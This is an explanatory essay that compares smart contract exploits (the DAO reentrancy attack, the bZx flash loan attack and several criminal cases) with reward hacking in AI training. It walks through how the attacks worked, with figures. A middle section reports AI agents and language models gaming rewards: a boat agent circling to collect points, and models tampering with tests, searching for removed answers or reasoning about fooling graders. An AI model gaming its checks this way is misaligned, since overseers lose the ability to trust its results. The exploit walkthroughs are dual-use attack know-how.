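# Smart contract exploits and what they show about objectives written as code

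## Smart contracts, reward functions and what they have in common

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when someone calls it, exactly as its code specifies. Programmers have used smart contracts to build currency exchanges, lending businesses and insurance policies that pay out without a clerk. Since 2016, other people have been taking money out of these contracts in ways the programmers did not foresee. An exploit is a use of a contract that its code permits, that its designers did not intend, and that takes value from others. The attacker takes the money by sending the contract an input it accepts, without needing a stolen password.

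A similar problem occurs in AI training. Developers write a program that scores an agent's behaviour and train the agent to get the highest score it can, but sometimes it learns to do so without doing the task. In both cases, code defines what earns a payout or a score, and an attacker or a training process searches for a way to get the most. How far the resemblance goes depends on how the two kinds of program work.

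### A ledger that runs programs

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each computer holds a full copy of the ledger. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, each linked to the one before it, and the computers use a consensus protocol to agree on what the next block contains. Nobody can alter or delete an entry afterwards. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, tracked a single currency. Ethereum introduced smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger.

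At any moment, Ethereum has a single public state, which consists of every account's balance and every contract's code and stored data. A transaction is a signed instruction that changes this state. A user account belongs to whoever holds its private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A contract account also has a balance, but only the contract's code can move it. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that only user accounts can send transactions, so contracts never start anything on their own. If the recipient of a transaction is another user, the transaction transfers ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency). If the recipient is a contract, the network runs the contract's code, and the data attached to the transaction specifies which function to run and with what arguments.

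The computer scientist Nick Szabo compared a smart contract to a vending machine, where the right inputs guarantee a certain output. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* includes a small program that works this way, selling cupcakes for 1 ETH each. When a buyer calls the purchase function, the code checks that the payment covers the order and that enough cupcakes remain, then deducts the order from stock and credits it to the buyer. Only the owner can call the function that restocks the machine.

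Even this toy contract behaves in ways a shopkeeper might not expect. The code requires a payment of at least the price but never returns the excess, so a buyer who sends 3 ETH for one cupcake gets no change. It also has no function for withdrawing ether, so the owner can never collect the takings. This does no harm in a teaching example, but a contract holding a hundred million dollars would follow its code just as exactly.

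Most developers write contracts in a language called Solidity, which a compiler translates into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the standard machine on which all contracts run. According to Ethereum's introduction for general readers, contracts can do essentially anything that computer programs can do. Anyone can deploy a contract or call one, and so can other contracts. The ability of contracts to call and build on one another without permission is called composability. Mistakes tend to stay because, as Qian and colleagues point out, nobody can edit the ledger, so programmers cannot patch a deployed contract as they would ordinary software. Some developers plan for this by building in a way to switch to new code, which gives whoever controls the switch a good deal of power.

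### Gas, atomic transactions and tokens

A program that never stopped would tie up every computer on the network. Ethereum therefore charges a fee for each computing step, measured in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction must set a gas limit in advance, which ensures that every transaction ends. *Gas and fees*, from the same documentation, gives the example of a simple transfer that uses 21,000 units of gas. At a price of 12 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the fee is 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. A call to a complicated contract uses more gas. If the code reaches the limit before it finishes, execution stops, the EVM cancels every change the transaction had made, and the sender still pays for the work done.

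A transaction can fail because it runs out of gas, conflicts with another transaction (for instance, by trying to spend the same money twice), or breaks a condition that a contract's author deliberately included. The cupcake contract has three such conditions. In each case the transaction reverts, meaning that the EVM restores the state from before it began.

An atomic transaction is a sequence of contract calls that either all take effect or are all undone, however many contracts are involved. A trader can borrow from one contract, buy on a second, sell on a third and repay the first, and if the last step fails, the loan is cancelled too. Flash loans, which require no collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction, depend entirely on this. In ordinary commerce, a merchant who buys goods in one town and cannot sell them in the next still owns the goods. On Ethereum,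 by contrast, anyone whose transaction fails partway, including an attacker, loses only the gas fee.

Ether is Ethereum's native asset. Other assets there are tokens, and a token is an entry in some contract's records. Solidity's *Introduction to Smart Contracts* explains that the balances of its sample coin exist only in the data storage of that coin's contract. Someone who owns fifty tokens has the number 50 beside their address in the contract's table, and a transfer subtracts from one row and adds to another. A convention called ERC-20 specifies which functions a token should offer, so developers can write contracts that handle tokens whose code they have never read.

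Token contracts can depart from the ERC-20 convention. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020), the design paper for an exchange, reports that several popular tokens, including Tether, omit a return value that ERC-20 requires from a transfer. The first version of the exchange treated the missing value as a failure and reverted valid transfers. The second version treats it as success.

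### An exchange that runs on a formula

Programmers have used smart contracts to build financial services known together as decentralized finance, or DeFi. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) names automated market makers, lending protocols and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady price) as DeFi's foundations.

An automated market maker (AMM) is a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and trades one for the other at a price set by its reserves. Traders exchange tokens with the pool, whereas a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers from a list of offers. The pool's tokens come from depositors called liquidity providers, who earn a fee on each trade. The fee is 0.3% on Uniswap, the exchange that Adams and colleagues designed.

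The simplest rule for setting the price is to keep the product of the two reserves constant. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, then x × y = k, and a trade must leave k where it was. A trader who pays in Δx therefore receives Δy such that

(x + Δx) × (y − Δy) = x × y, which gives Δy = y × Δx / (x + Δx).

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, illustrate the rule with a pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin. The ratio of the reserves gives a quoted price of 1 ETH per WBTC. If a trader pays in 1 ETH, the formula returns 10 × 1 / 11, or about 0.909 WBTC, so the trader has paid 1.10 ETH per WBTC. The gap between the quoted price and the executed one is slippage, here 10%. In the paper's own example, the trader pays in 10 ETH and receives 5 WBTC at 2 ETH each, so slippage is 100%. In general,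 the trader pays (x + Δx) / y per unit against a quote of x / y, so slippage equals Δx / x, the size of the payment relative to the reserve it goes into.

The trade also changes the price for the next trader. After the 10 ETH purchase, the pool holds 20 ETH and 5 WBTC, and the price is 4 ETH per WBTC. In general, a purchase multiplies the price by (1 + Δx / x)², which is 1.21 for the small trade and 4 for the large one, which was as large as the pool's ETH reserve. In a deep pool, an ordinary purchase barely moves the price.

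Nobody employed by the exchange corrects this. Other traders do it for profit, by selling WBTC into the pool until the quote matches the price elsewhere. Adams and colleagues rely on exactly this behaviour when they argue that the pool's price tends to follow the market. (Uniswap's fee alters the sums slightly. The contract takes 0.3% off the incoming amount before it applies the rule, so 1 ETH buys 0.907 WBTC instead of 0.909, and the product creeps upward with each trade.)

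### A lender that needs to know a price

A lending contract can't enforce repayment in court if a borrower disappears, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Qin and colleagues found that platforms required between 125% and 150% of the loan's value. At 150%, a borrower who wants $100 of one token must first deposit $150 of another, and loses more than they took if they don't repay. If the collateral falls too far in value, the platform can liquidate it, which means selling it to cover the debt.

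The scheme works only if the contract has the right value for the collateral, but a contract cannot look up a price outside the blockchain. Ethereum's designers excluded outside data on purpose, because every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same code, and a figure fetched from a website could make their results differ. A contract therefore depends on a price oracle, a source that supplies prices the contract cannot compute from its own records.

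Some oracles are outside parties who report prices to the blockchain. *A First Look into DeFi Oracles* (2020) examined four platforms that relied on such reports, including the lenders MakerDAO and Compound. Other contracts take the price from an AMM's reserves, so they don't have to trust a reporter. Adams and colleagues judged the first version of Uniswap unsafe for this purpose because its price was easy to move. A trader could buy from the pool, trigger another contract that acted on the inflated price, and sell back, possibly all in one atomic transaction.

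If a lender required 150% collateral and read the price of WBTC from the toy pool just after the 10 ETH purchase, it would value one WBTC at 4 ETH and lend 2.67 ETH against it, even though the token sold for 1 ETH everywhere else. The lending code would contain no error in the usual sense, because it would divide 4 by 1.5 correctly.

### Reward functions and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying things and receiving a number after each attempt. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and reward code is the program that computes it. The policy is the agent's way of choosing what to do in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. This procedure doesn't take into account why the designer chose that number.

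Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, involves the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets, not for progress around the course, but Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

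The game had not malfunctioned. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place the fault in the description of the task, since the learning algorithm did what it was designed to do. They add that a researcher testing only how well the algorithm finds high scores would count the result in the lagoon as a success. Whether it is a failure depends on what the researcher intended, which is not written in the code.

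Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which captures what the designer cares about. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, two reward functions meet this condition only if one is constant, and so doesn't distinguish between policies, or if both rank every policy the same way. With almost any imperfect proxy, some change in behaviour would therefore raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent will find such a change in a given training run.

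Much of the reward code in use today consists of software tests. A developer takes a real bug from a public project, gives it to a language model, and rewards the model if its fix passes a hidden set of tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team observes that such tests check only the final state of the code, so a model can earn the reward by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for the answer on hard problems, even though Gui had removed it from the environment. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviewed the year's evidence and concluded that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but found mixed evidence on whether they do it more often.

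### The comparison

The parts line up as follows.

| Part | Smart contracts | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| The program that pays | Contract | Reward code |
| What looks for payments | Attacker | Trained policy |
| What it collects | Payout in ether or tokens | Reward |
| What the program's author wanted | Designer's intent | Designer's intent |

The last row is the same on both sides, and the intent is not part of the calculation in either case. The boat scored points because it hit the lagoon targets, and an exploited lender pays out because the collateral passes its check. The attacker and the policy are less alike. An attacker picks a target and plans the theft, while training shifts a policy toward whatever scored well. However, Rogero cites recent models that reason explicitly about how to fool the program grading them.

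The comparison between the two fields goes back at least to *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, by Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016), and ten years of exploits have since added examples. These exploits show more generally what can happen when a general-purpose program automatically gives out money or reward and something searches for a way to get the most of it. Smart contracts are an unusually good source of evidence because a drained contract leaves its code, the attacker's transactions and the sum lost on a public ledger, whereas a laboratory can keep a case of reward hacking private.

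## The DAO hack and the gap between code and intent

The first exploit to threaten Ethereum as a whole came in June 2016, less than a year after the network opened. Its target was The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization), an investment fund that ran as a smart contract and had no managers. Investors sent ether to the contract in exchange for tokens. Token holders proposed projects, debated them and voted on which to fund, and the contract paid out the money. Osterrieder (2025) reports in lecture slides that the token sale raised $150 million in 28 days and that the fund held 14% of all ether at its peak.

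A majority of token holders could in principle have outvoted a minority indefinitely and spent the minority's money on projects it disliked. The fund's designers therefore included a function called splitDAO, which let investors leave by moving their proportional share of the ether into a new fund, known as a child DAO. *The DAO Incident* (2024) explains that the contract had no function for turning tokens directly back into ether, so splitting was also how investors got their money out.

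### Reentrancy in a toy bank

The flaw in splitDAO is easier to see in a smaller contract. Suppose a bank contract keeps a table of what each depositor owns, and its withdrawal function does three things in order:

1. It looks up the caller's balance in the table.
2. It sends the caller that much ether.
3. It sets the caller's balance to zero.

This works if the caller is a person with a user account. But the caller can also be a contract, and when a contract receives ether, the EVM can run some of that contract's code, called its fallback function, before the sender's code continues. An attacker can write a fallback function that calls the bank's withdrawal function again. At that moment the bank has completed step 2 but not step 3, so the table still shows the full balance. Calling a contract again before its first call has finished updating its records is known as reentrancy.

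Say the bank holds 40 ETH, of which 30 belong to Alice and 10 to the attacker's contract.

| Moment | Ether in the bank | Attacker's balance in the table | Ether the attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| First payment | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Second payment, inside the first call | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Third payment, inside the second call | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth payment, inside the third call | 0 | 10 | 40 |
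| All four calls finish | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The attacker's code stops after the fourth payment, because a fifth would fail and might revert the whole transaction. The four calls then finish, innermost first, and each sets the attacker's balance to zero. Repeating this has no further effect, so it causes no error. The table still credits Alice with 30 ETH, but the bank is empty.

The bank's author presumably assumed that the balances in the table add up to the ether in the bank. A property that must hold in every state a program can reach is called an invariant, and this one fails between steps 2 and 3. After the first payment, the balances add up to 40 while the bank holds 30. The mismatch would be harmless if nobody could act before step 3, but the payment in step 2 lets the attacker do so.

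### The same steps in splitDAO

The DAO's function had more parts. It began by working out how much ether the investor should take along:

share = investor's tokens × ether in the fund / total tokens

The contract recorded the last two figures when the split was first set up, so they stayed fixed. The function sent the share to the child DAO. Next it wrote a log entry under the comment "Burn DAO Tokens", although it had not yet burned the tokens. It then paid the investor any rewards due from earlier projects. It reduced the total supply and set the investor's token balance to zero only after these payments.

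The large transfer went to the child DAO, where the attacker had no code of their own to run. But the small reward payment, on a line that a programmer had annotated "be nice, and get his rewards", ran the attacker's fallback function, which called splitDAO again. Since the attacker's token balance had not changed and the other two figures were fixed, the contract calculated the same share and sent it a second time. In a fund of 1 million ether, an investor with 1% of the tokens would move 10,000 ether with one ordinary split and 200,000 with twenty nested splits.

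Gas did not prevent the repeated calls, because the reward payment passed along the transaction's remaining gas, which was enough for the attacker's code to make another call. Gas did limit how many calls fit into one transaction, so the attacker ran the attack many times. Before each batch of calls finished, the attacker moved the tokens to a second account so that setting the first account's balance to zero would not erase them.

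### The loss and the hard fork

*Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016), published on the day of the theft, put the loss at more than 2 million ether, then worth $40 million. The usual figure for the final loss is about 3.6 million ether. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) put the loss at $150 million, but that is roughly what the whole fund had raised.

Reentrancy was already known before the theft. Hacking Distributed noted that the security firm Least Authority had identified the problem in an audit of the EVM, and that the programmer Peter Vessenes had recently blogged about it. Osterrieder dates the warning about splitDAO itself to 9 June, eight days before the theft. On 10 June, Reitwiessner (2016), in *Smart Contract Security*, acknowledged on Ethereum's official blog that some patterns first considered best practice had turned out to be anti-patterns. He and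 his colleagues had updated Solidity's documentation, but he doubted that most people were following the changes, so a careful programmer who had learned from the published examples could easily have written an unsafe contract.

The attacker could not spend the ether immediately, because a child DAO's rules locked its funds for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to prepare a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that is incompatible with older software. On 20 July 2016, computers running the new software moved the ether from The DAO and its child funds into a refund contract, where investors could exchange their tokens for ether. The fork made a one-off change to the balances and left the record of the theft on the ledger. Some participants refused to install the new software because they believed nobody should be able to reverse a valid transaction. They kept using the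 original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

### Two repairs

Programmers can fix the toy bank by swapping steps 2 and 3. If the bank sets the attacker's balance to zero before it sends the ether, the second call reads a balance of zero and pays nothing, so the attacker leaves with only the 10 ETH they deposited. The function must also revert if the payment fails, or an honest depositor would lose both the ether and the record of it. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) advised programmers to avoid calling other contracts, or to make the call the last thing a function does.

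Another repair is a lock, usually called a reentrancy guard. The withdrawal function sets a stored flag when it starts and clears it when it ends, and a call that arrives while the flag is set reverts. A lock is useful when a function has to do something after the payment, but it protects only the functions that check it. Some later attacks entered through a different contract that relied on the half-updated records.

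A third idea, checking at the start of every function that the contract's records match its ether, is not enough by itself. It would stop the attack on the toy bank, because the second call would compare balances of 40 with holdings of 30. But Hacking Distributed described a 31-line token contract that checked its invariants this way and was still open to attack. The attacker starts a withdrawal, which lowers the contract's count of its own ether. During the payment, the attacker deposits the same ether again and transfers the credit to a second address. The contract now holds more than its count shows, and the attacker can drain the excess.

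### The argument that code is law

Nobody disputes what The DAO's contract did. People do disagree about whether the attacker stole anything. According to the view known as "code is law", whatever a blockchain program allows is allowed. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The code was the published agreement between the contract's users.
2. Users accepted that agreement when they put money in.
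3. The code, running exactly as published, paid the attacker.
4. The attacker was therefore owed the money.

The DAO's organisers had all but stated the first premise in their published terms, which said that the code governed the fund and that no other description could add to it. The argument is also attractive because it gives everyone the same notice of the rules. If intentions counted too, anyone who lost money could claim afterwards that the contract was supposed to do something else. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, raised a similar worry in a brief to a New York court, accusing prosecutors of imposing "novel and retroactive rules" on software developers.

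Contract law routinely binds people to documents they have never read, so many investors' inability to read Solidity is not a strong objection to the second premise. A better objection is that courts can also undo some bargains in which one side knowingly took advantage of the other's obvious mistake, such as a misprint.

The larger problem is the move from the third step to the fourth, which works only if nothing except the code binds the parties. Neither the code nor a user's deposit can establish that, and laws against fraud and market manipulation apply to people whatever software they use. The hard fork is also a problem for the argument, because Ethereum's own rules are code too, and the people running that code replaced it. A defender of "code is law" can accept the fork as one more thing the software allowed, but then the attacker had no lasting claim to the ether. Or they can reject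 the fork and move to Ethereum Classic, which is at least consistent.

### Exploits as differences between implementation and intent

*Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published two days after the theft, lists the major contract failures up to then by type. The DAO appears under reentrancy, beside a token from the lending project Maker. Another group is naming mix-ups, such as the one in Rubixi, a pyramid scheme. Its programmers renamed the contract but not the function that made its caller the owner, so anyone could call that function and take over. A third group is contracts that published data that should have been secret, including a casino that exposed the seed for its random numbers.

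The EVM executed the code correctly in all of these cases. Buterin argued that they all involved a difference between implementation and intent, which he took to be the definition of theft from a contract. By that definition, if a contract does exactly what its creators intended, someone who takes its money has received a donation. He added that intent is complicated and hard to write down, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it as a test.

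*Ethereum's Not-so-Smart Contracts* proposes that a contract's author first document its intent in terms the parties can understand. Any deviation from that document then counts as a bug, and the parties need some way to correct it. Much later, Buterin described security as minimizing the gap between what the user intends and how the system behaves, as Shibu reports in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*. That is a different standard, because a contract's author and its users may want different things.

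### Arbitrage, giveaways and rescues

Under the definition given earlier, an exploit is a use that the code permits, that the designers did not intend, and that takes value from others. Arbitrage meets the first and third conditions but not the second. After the 10 ETH purchase in the toy exchange, the pool held 20 ETH and 5 WBTC. If WBTC still costs 1 ETH elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy 5 WBTC there for 5 ETH and sell them to the pool for 10 ETH. The 5 ETH profit is the amount the first trader overpaid. The exchange's designers rely on such trades to correct the price, so this isn't an exploit.

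Liquidation is similar. Suppose the collateral behind a $100 loan falls from $150 to $115. The lending contract might let any stranger repay the $100 and take $105 of the collateral, leaving the borrower with $10. The borrower may be unhappy, but the designers offered the $5 on purpose to protect the lenders. If the stranger had artificially pushed the price down first, most people would call it an attack, even though the same function would run with the same checks, so the function call alone doesn't show whether a liquidation was legitimate.

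A developer might write a contract that gives its whole balance to anyone who asks, intending it as a giveaway. Another developer might write the same contract by accident, after forgetting to check who is calling. The two programs can be identical, but emptying the contract is an exploit only in the second case. No procedure that looks only at the code can therefore tell exploits from intended uses, because it would have to give different answers for the same input. "Code is law" avoids the problem by treating both contracts as gifts, including the one written by mistake.

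White-hat rescues test the last part of the definition. Within days of the DAO theft, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to child DAOs before anyone else could steal it. Their transactions looked much like the attacker's, and The DAO's designers had not intended them either. Unlike the attacker, the volunteers meant to give the money back and did, but someone watching the ledger that day could not have been sure of either. A rescuer who keeps a tenth as a reward no one agreed to has still taken value from others.

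### Mango Markets

American judges have since heard these arguments in three criminal cases. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform for trading and borrowing. Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* (2024) describes the trades. Eisenberg first took a large position in futures that would gain if Mango's own token, MNGO, went up. He then bought a lot of MNGO, which few people traded, on several marketplaces. Its price shot up, which raised the value of his futures, and he borrowed against them. He withdrew the borrowed assets, stopped buying MNGO and let the loan default. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* adds that he was trading with himself on Mango. Eisenberg called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy".

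In 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that pressing its "borrow" button involved a promise to repay. The judge also reasoned that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

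This comes close to the first premise of "code is law", but the judge applied it only to what happened on Mango. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that he did not consider Mango's functions relevant to the purchases of MNGO elsewhere, which he judged by their effect on the broader market. A trader therefore can't defend moving a price on one exchange by pointing to the code of another.

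Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a December 2025 brief, reported by DL News, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they had repaid the loan. They argued that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, and that humans could pause or change it, as they did after the attack. The appeal appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

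Mango published the guide before the loss, so it is evidence of intent that doesn't depend on what anyone said afterward. Eisenberg's trades meet the three-part definition of an exploit whichever way the appeal goes, because the code lent against an inflated price, the designers did not want it to, and other users lost their deposits.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million in April 2023 from three traders who ran bots that profited from other people's pending trades. When a bot detected a large pending purchase, it bought the same token first and sold it after the purchase raised the price. Traders call the potential profit from choosing and ordering transactions maximal extractable value (MEV), and they call these programs MEV bots.

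Ethereum picks a validator, a participant who has staked ether, to propose each new block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the block for them. A server called a relay hides the block's contents until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it, so that the validator can't look at profitable transactions and rearrange them. According to ForkLog, the brothers acquired 16 validators for 529.5 ETH, about $880,000 at the time.

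DL News' *Court dispatch* explains how the brothers used their validators. When the network chose one of them, the brothers submitted bait transactions that looked like purchases of rarely traded tokens. The bots arranged to spend $25 million on those tokens in order to resell them moments later. The brothers then sent the relay an invalid signature, and it revealed the contents of the block. In a new version of the block, they replaced their purchases with sales. The bots paid the $25 million and were left with tokens they could not sell.

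Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes, and much of the argument was about what participants had implicitly promised. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency think tank, argued in a brief that the prosecution's "honest validator" theory was alien to how the industry worked. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that jurors deliberated for three days after a three-week trial and could not agree. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

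At a hearing in 2026, the brothers' side argued that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Clarke asked about the penalty that Ethereum had imposed on their validator for the invalid signature: "Does that operate like a rule?" The defence lawyer answered that it was only a disincentive. The prosecutor replied that MEV-Boost's specifications described it as designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and that its developers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The bots' owners had also testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen.

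Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could have influenced the victims' decisions. She added that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The invalid signature contained false information, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the false fields had no effect on the relay's behaviour. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) notes that the acquittal also covered money laundering. The acquittal is probably final because, under the 1977 Supreme Court decision *United States v. Martin Linen Supply*, prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked. They could appeal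 in Eisenberg's case because there was a jury verdict for a higher court to restore.

The headline on Toon's article goes further than the ruling. Clarke decided only whether the evidence could support the charges. She wrote that the question was not whether the brothers' conduct "was right or moral", or even whether it broke some other law. The case also only marginally fits the definition used here, because a relay is an ordinary server, not a smart contract. But it does show that a question about "the designer's intent" can have several answers. The relay's developers wanted to keep blocks hidden, the bots' owners wanted to profit from other traders, and those traders presumably wanted the bots to leave them alone.

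A jury in the same city had reached the opposite verdict the month before. In 2021 someone took more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, an exchange that had copied Uniswap's code and changed the fee calculation in one place but not in another. This made the check on the product of the reserves too weak by a factor of 100. In a pool of 10 and 10, a trader could leave 10 of one token and little more than 0.1 of the other, and the contract would accept the trade. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that the defendant, a cybersecurity consultant, said he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code. According to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*, closing arguments centred on a charge of computer fraud, and his lawyers told the jury that he had not damaged the exchange. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted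 Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that on 7 October 2026 the jurors found him guilty of fraud and money laundering after about two hours.

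## Flash loans and the search for the most profitable attack

Eisenberg needed money of his own to drive up the price of MNGO. Many attackers don't, because they can use a flash loan to borrow it for the few moments an attack takes. *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost* (Kou and Shen, 2026) examined 901 reconstructed exploits from 2017 to October 2026. Of the 149 that involved manipulating a price or an oracle, 84.6% used some form of flash loan.

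### Why the lender is safe

In a flash loan, the lending contract sends tokens to the borrower's contract, runs the borrower's code, and then checks that the tokens have come back with the fee, in one atomic transaction. If they haven't, the whole transaction reverts and the lender has its tokens back, so it doesn't need to know who the borrower is. Qin and colleagues point out that anyone can borrow a lender's whole pool this way, and that the lender's only remaining risk is a flaw in the contracts or the blockchain itself.

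A start-up called Marble proposed flash loans in 2018, and the lending platform Aave began advertising them in January 2020. *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021) lists the fees at the time: 0.3% on Uniswap, 0.09% on Aave, almost nothing on the exchange dYdX, and nothing on the lending platform bZx. Most early borrowers were doing ordinary business. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, most of them for arbitrage or liquidations. One trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, swapped it for another stablecoin and back through two pools with slightly different prices, and made about $16,000.

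An attacker can borrow on the same terms, so someone with a few dollars for gas can trade with millions and loses only the gas if the attack fails. The attacker can also rehearse for free on a private copy of the blockchain. Because no other transaction can come between the steps of the attack, the prices in the rehearsal will match the real ones exactly, provided the relevant contracts haven't changed by the time the real transaction runs. If they have, the attacker's code can revert the transaction.

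### The bZx attack of 15 February 2020

The first well-known flash loan attack came weeks after Aave's launch. Its target, bZx, let customers bet with borrowed money. A customer who expected ETH to fall against WBTC could open a short position by depositing some ETH. bZx then added ETH from its lenders and sold the whole amount for WBTC. If ETH fell, the WBTC would buy back more ETH than the customer owed.

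bZx's order went to Uniswap, where the pool held only 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, a price of 36.55 ETH per WBTC. The attacker didn't care whether the short made money. Its purpose was to make bZx buy a large amount of WBTC from a small pool, so that the attacker could then sell WBTC to the same pool at an inflated price. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the steps, all of which took place in one transaction.

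| Step | Attacker's ETH in hand | Uniswap's quote afterwards (ETH per WBTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow 10,000 ETH from dYdX | 10,000 | 36.55 |
| Deposit 5,500 ETH with the lender Compound and borrow 112 WBTC | 4,500 | 36.55 |
| Deposit 1,300 ETH with bZx and open a short with fivefold leverage | 3,200 | about 328 |
| Sell the 112 WBTC to Uniswap for 6,871.41 ETH | 10,071.41 | 11.50 |
| Repay dYdX | 71.41 | 11.50 |

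In the third step, bZx added 4,337.62 ETH to the attacker's 1,300 and paid 5,637.62 ETH for 51.35 WBTC, an average of 109.79 ETH each, or three times the market price. The pool's quoted price rose even higher, to about 328 ETH, because the last part of a large purchase costs the most. That price is the ratio of the roughly 8,455 ETH and 25.7 WBTC left in the pool. The attacker then sold WBTC into this pool at an average of 61.35 ETH.

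After its purchase, bZx held WBTC worth about 2,000 ETH to cover more than 4,300 ETH of its lenders' money. Its contracts included a check that should have rejected a position with such a large shortfall, but the code did not call it properly. If the check had run, the whole transaction would have reverted, including the loan from dYdX.

The attacker made only 71.41 ETH inside the transaction. The rest of the profit was in Compound, which still held the 5,500 ETH of collateral against a debt of 112 WBTC. Recovering the collateral was worthwhile as long as WBTC cost less than 49.10 ETH. Over the next two days the attacker bought WBTC in small amounts, to avoid slippage, and spent 4,377.72 ETH to repay the debt. This second part carried an ordinary market risk that the flash loan had not removed. The total profit was

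71.41 + 5,500 − 4,377.72 = 1,193.69 ETH,

which Qin and colleagues valued at about $350,000. (Cao and colleagues traced the same transactions and arrived at 1,244 ETH.)

bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ETH, nearly twice what the attacker gained. Much of the difference was available to arbitrageurs, since the attacker had left Uniswap selling WBTC for 11.50 ETH when it was worth more than three times as much elsewhere.

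An attacker who moves a price this far can recover most of the cost by trading back through the same pool. In the toy pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a trader who buys 5 WBTC for 10 ETH and immediately sells them back gets the 10 ETH again, less fees. Kou and Shen found this kind of round trip in 51% of the price manipulations. Only 6.7% of the attackers moved a price by trading and then took their profit without returning to the pool. Kou and Shen conclude that for most attacks, the costs that matter are gas, loan fees and competition from other attackers.

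### Choosing the amounts

The bZx attacker had to decide how much ETH to deposit with Compound and how much with bZx. Qin and colleagues treated this as a constrained optimization problem, which means finding the values that maximize a quantity within set limits. They wrote each contract call as a function that takes the state of the blockchain and an amount, and returns the next state. Chaining the functions gives a formula for the attacker's final balance that depends only on the amounts.

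For bZx there are two variables: p₁, the ETH deposited with Compound, and p₂, the ETH deposited with bZx. Compound lent 75% of the collateral's value at a price of 36.48 ETH per WBTC, so the attacker could borrow

w = 0.75 × p₁ / 36.48 WBTC.

bZx's own collateral rule reduced the fivefold leverage a little, so it sold

s = 5 × p₂ / 1.153 ETH.

If x is the pool's ETH at the start and k is the product of its reserves, the constant-product rule gives the ETH the attacker receives for the WBTC. Leaving out Uniswap's fee, it is

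R = (x + s) − k / (k / (x + s) + w).

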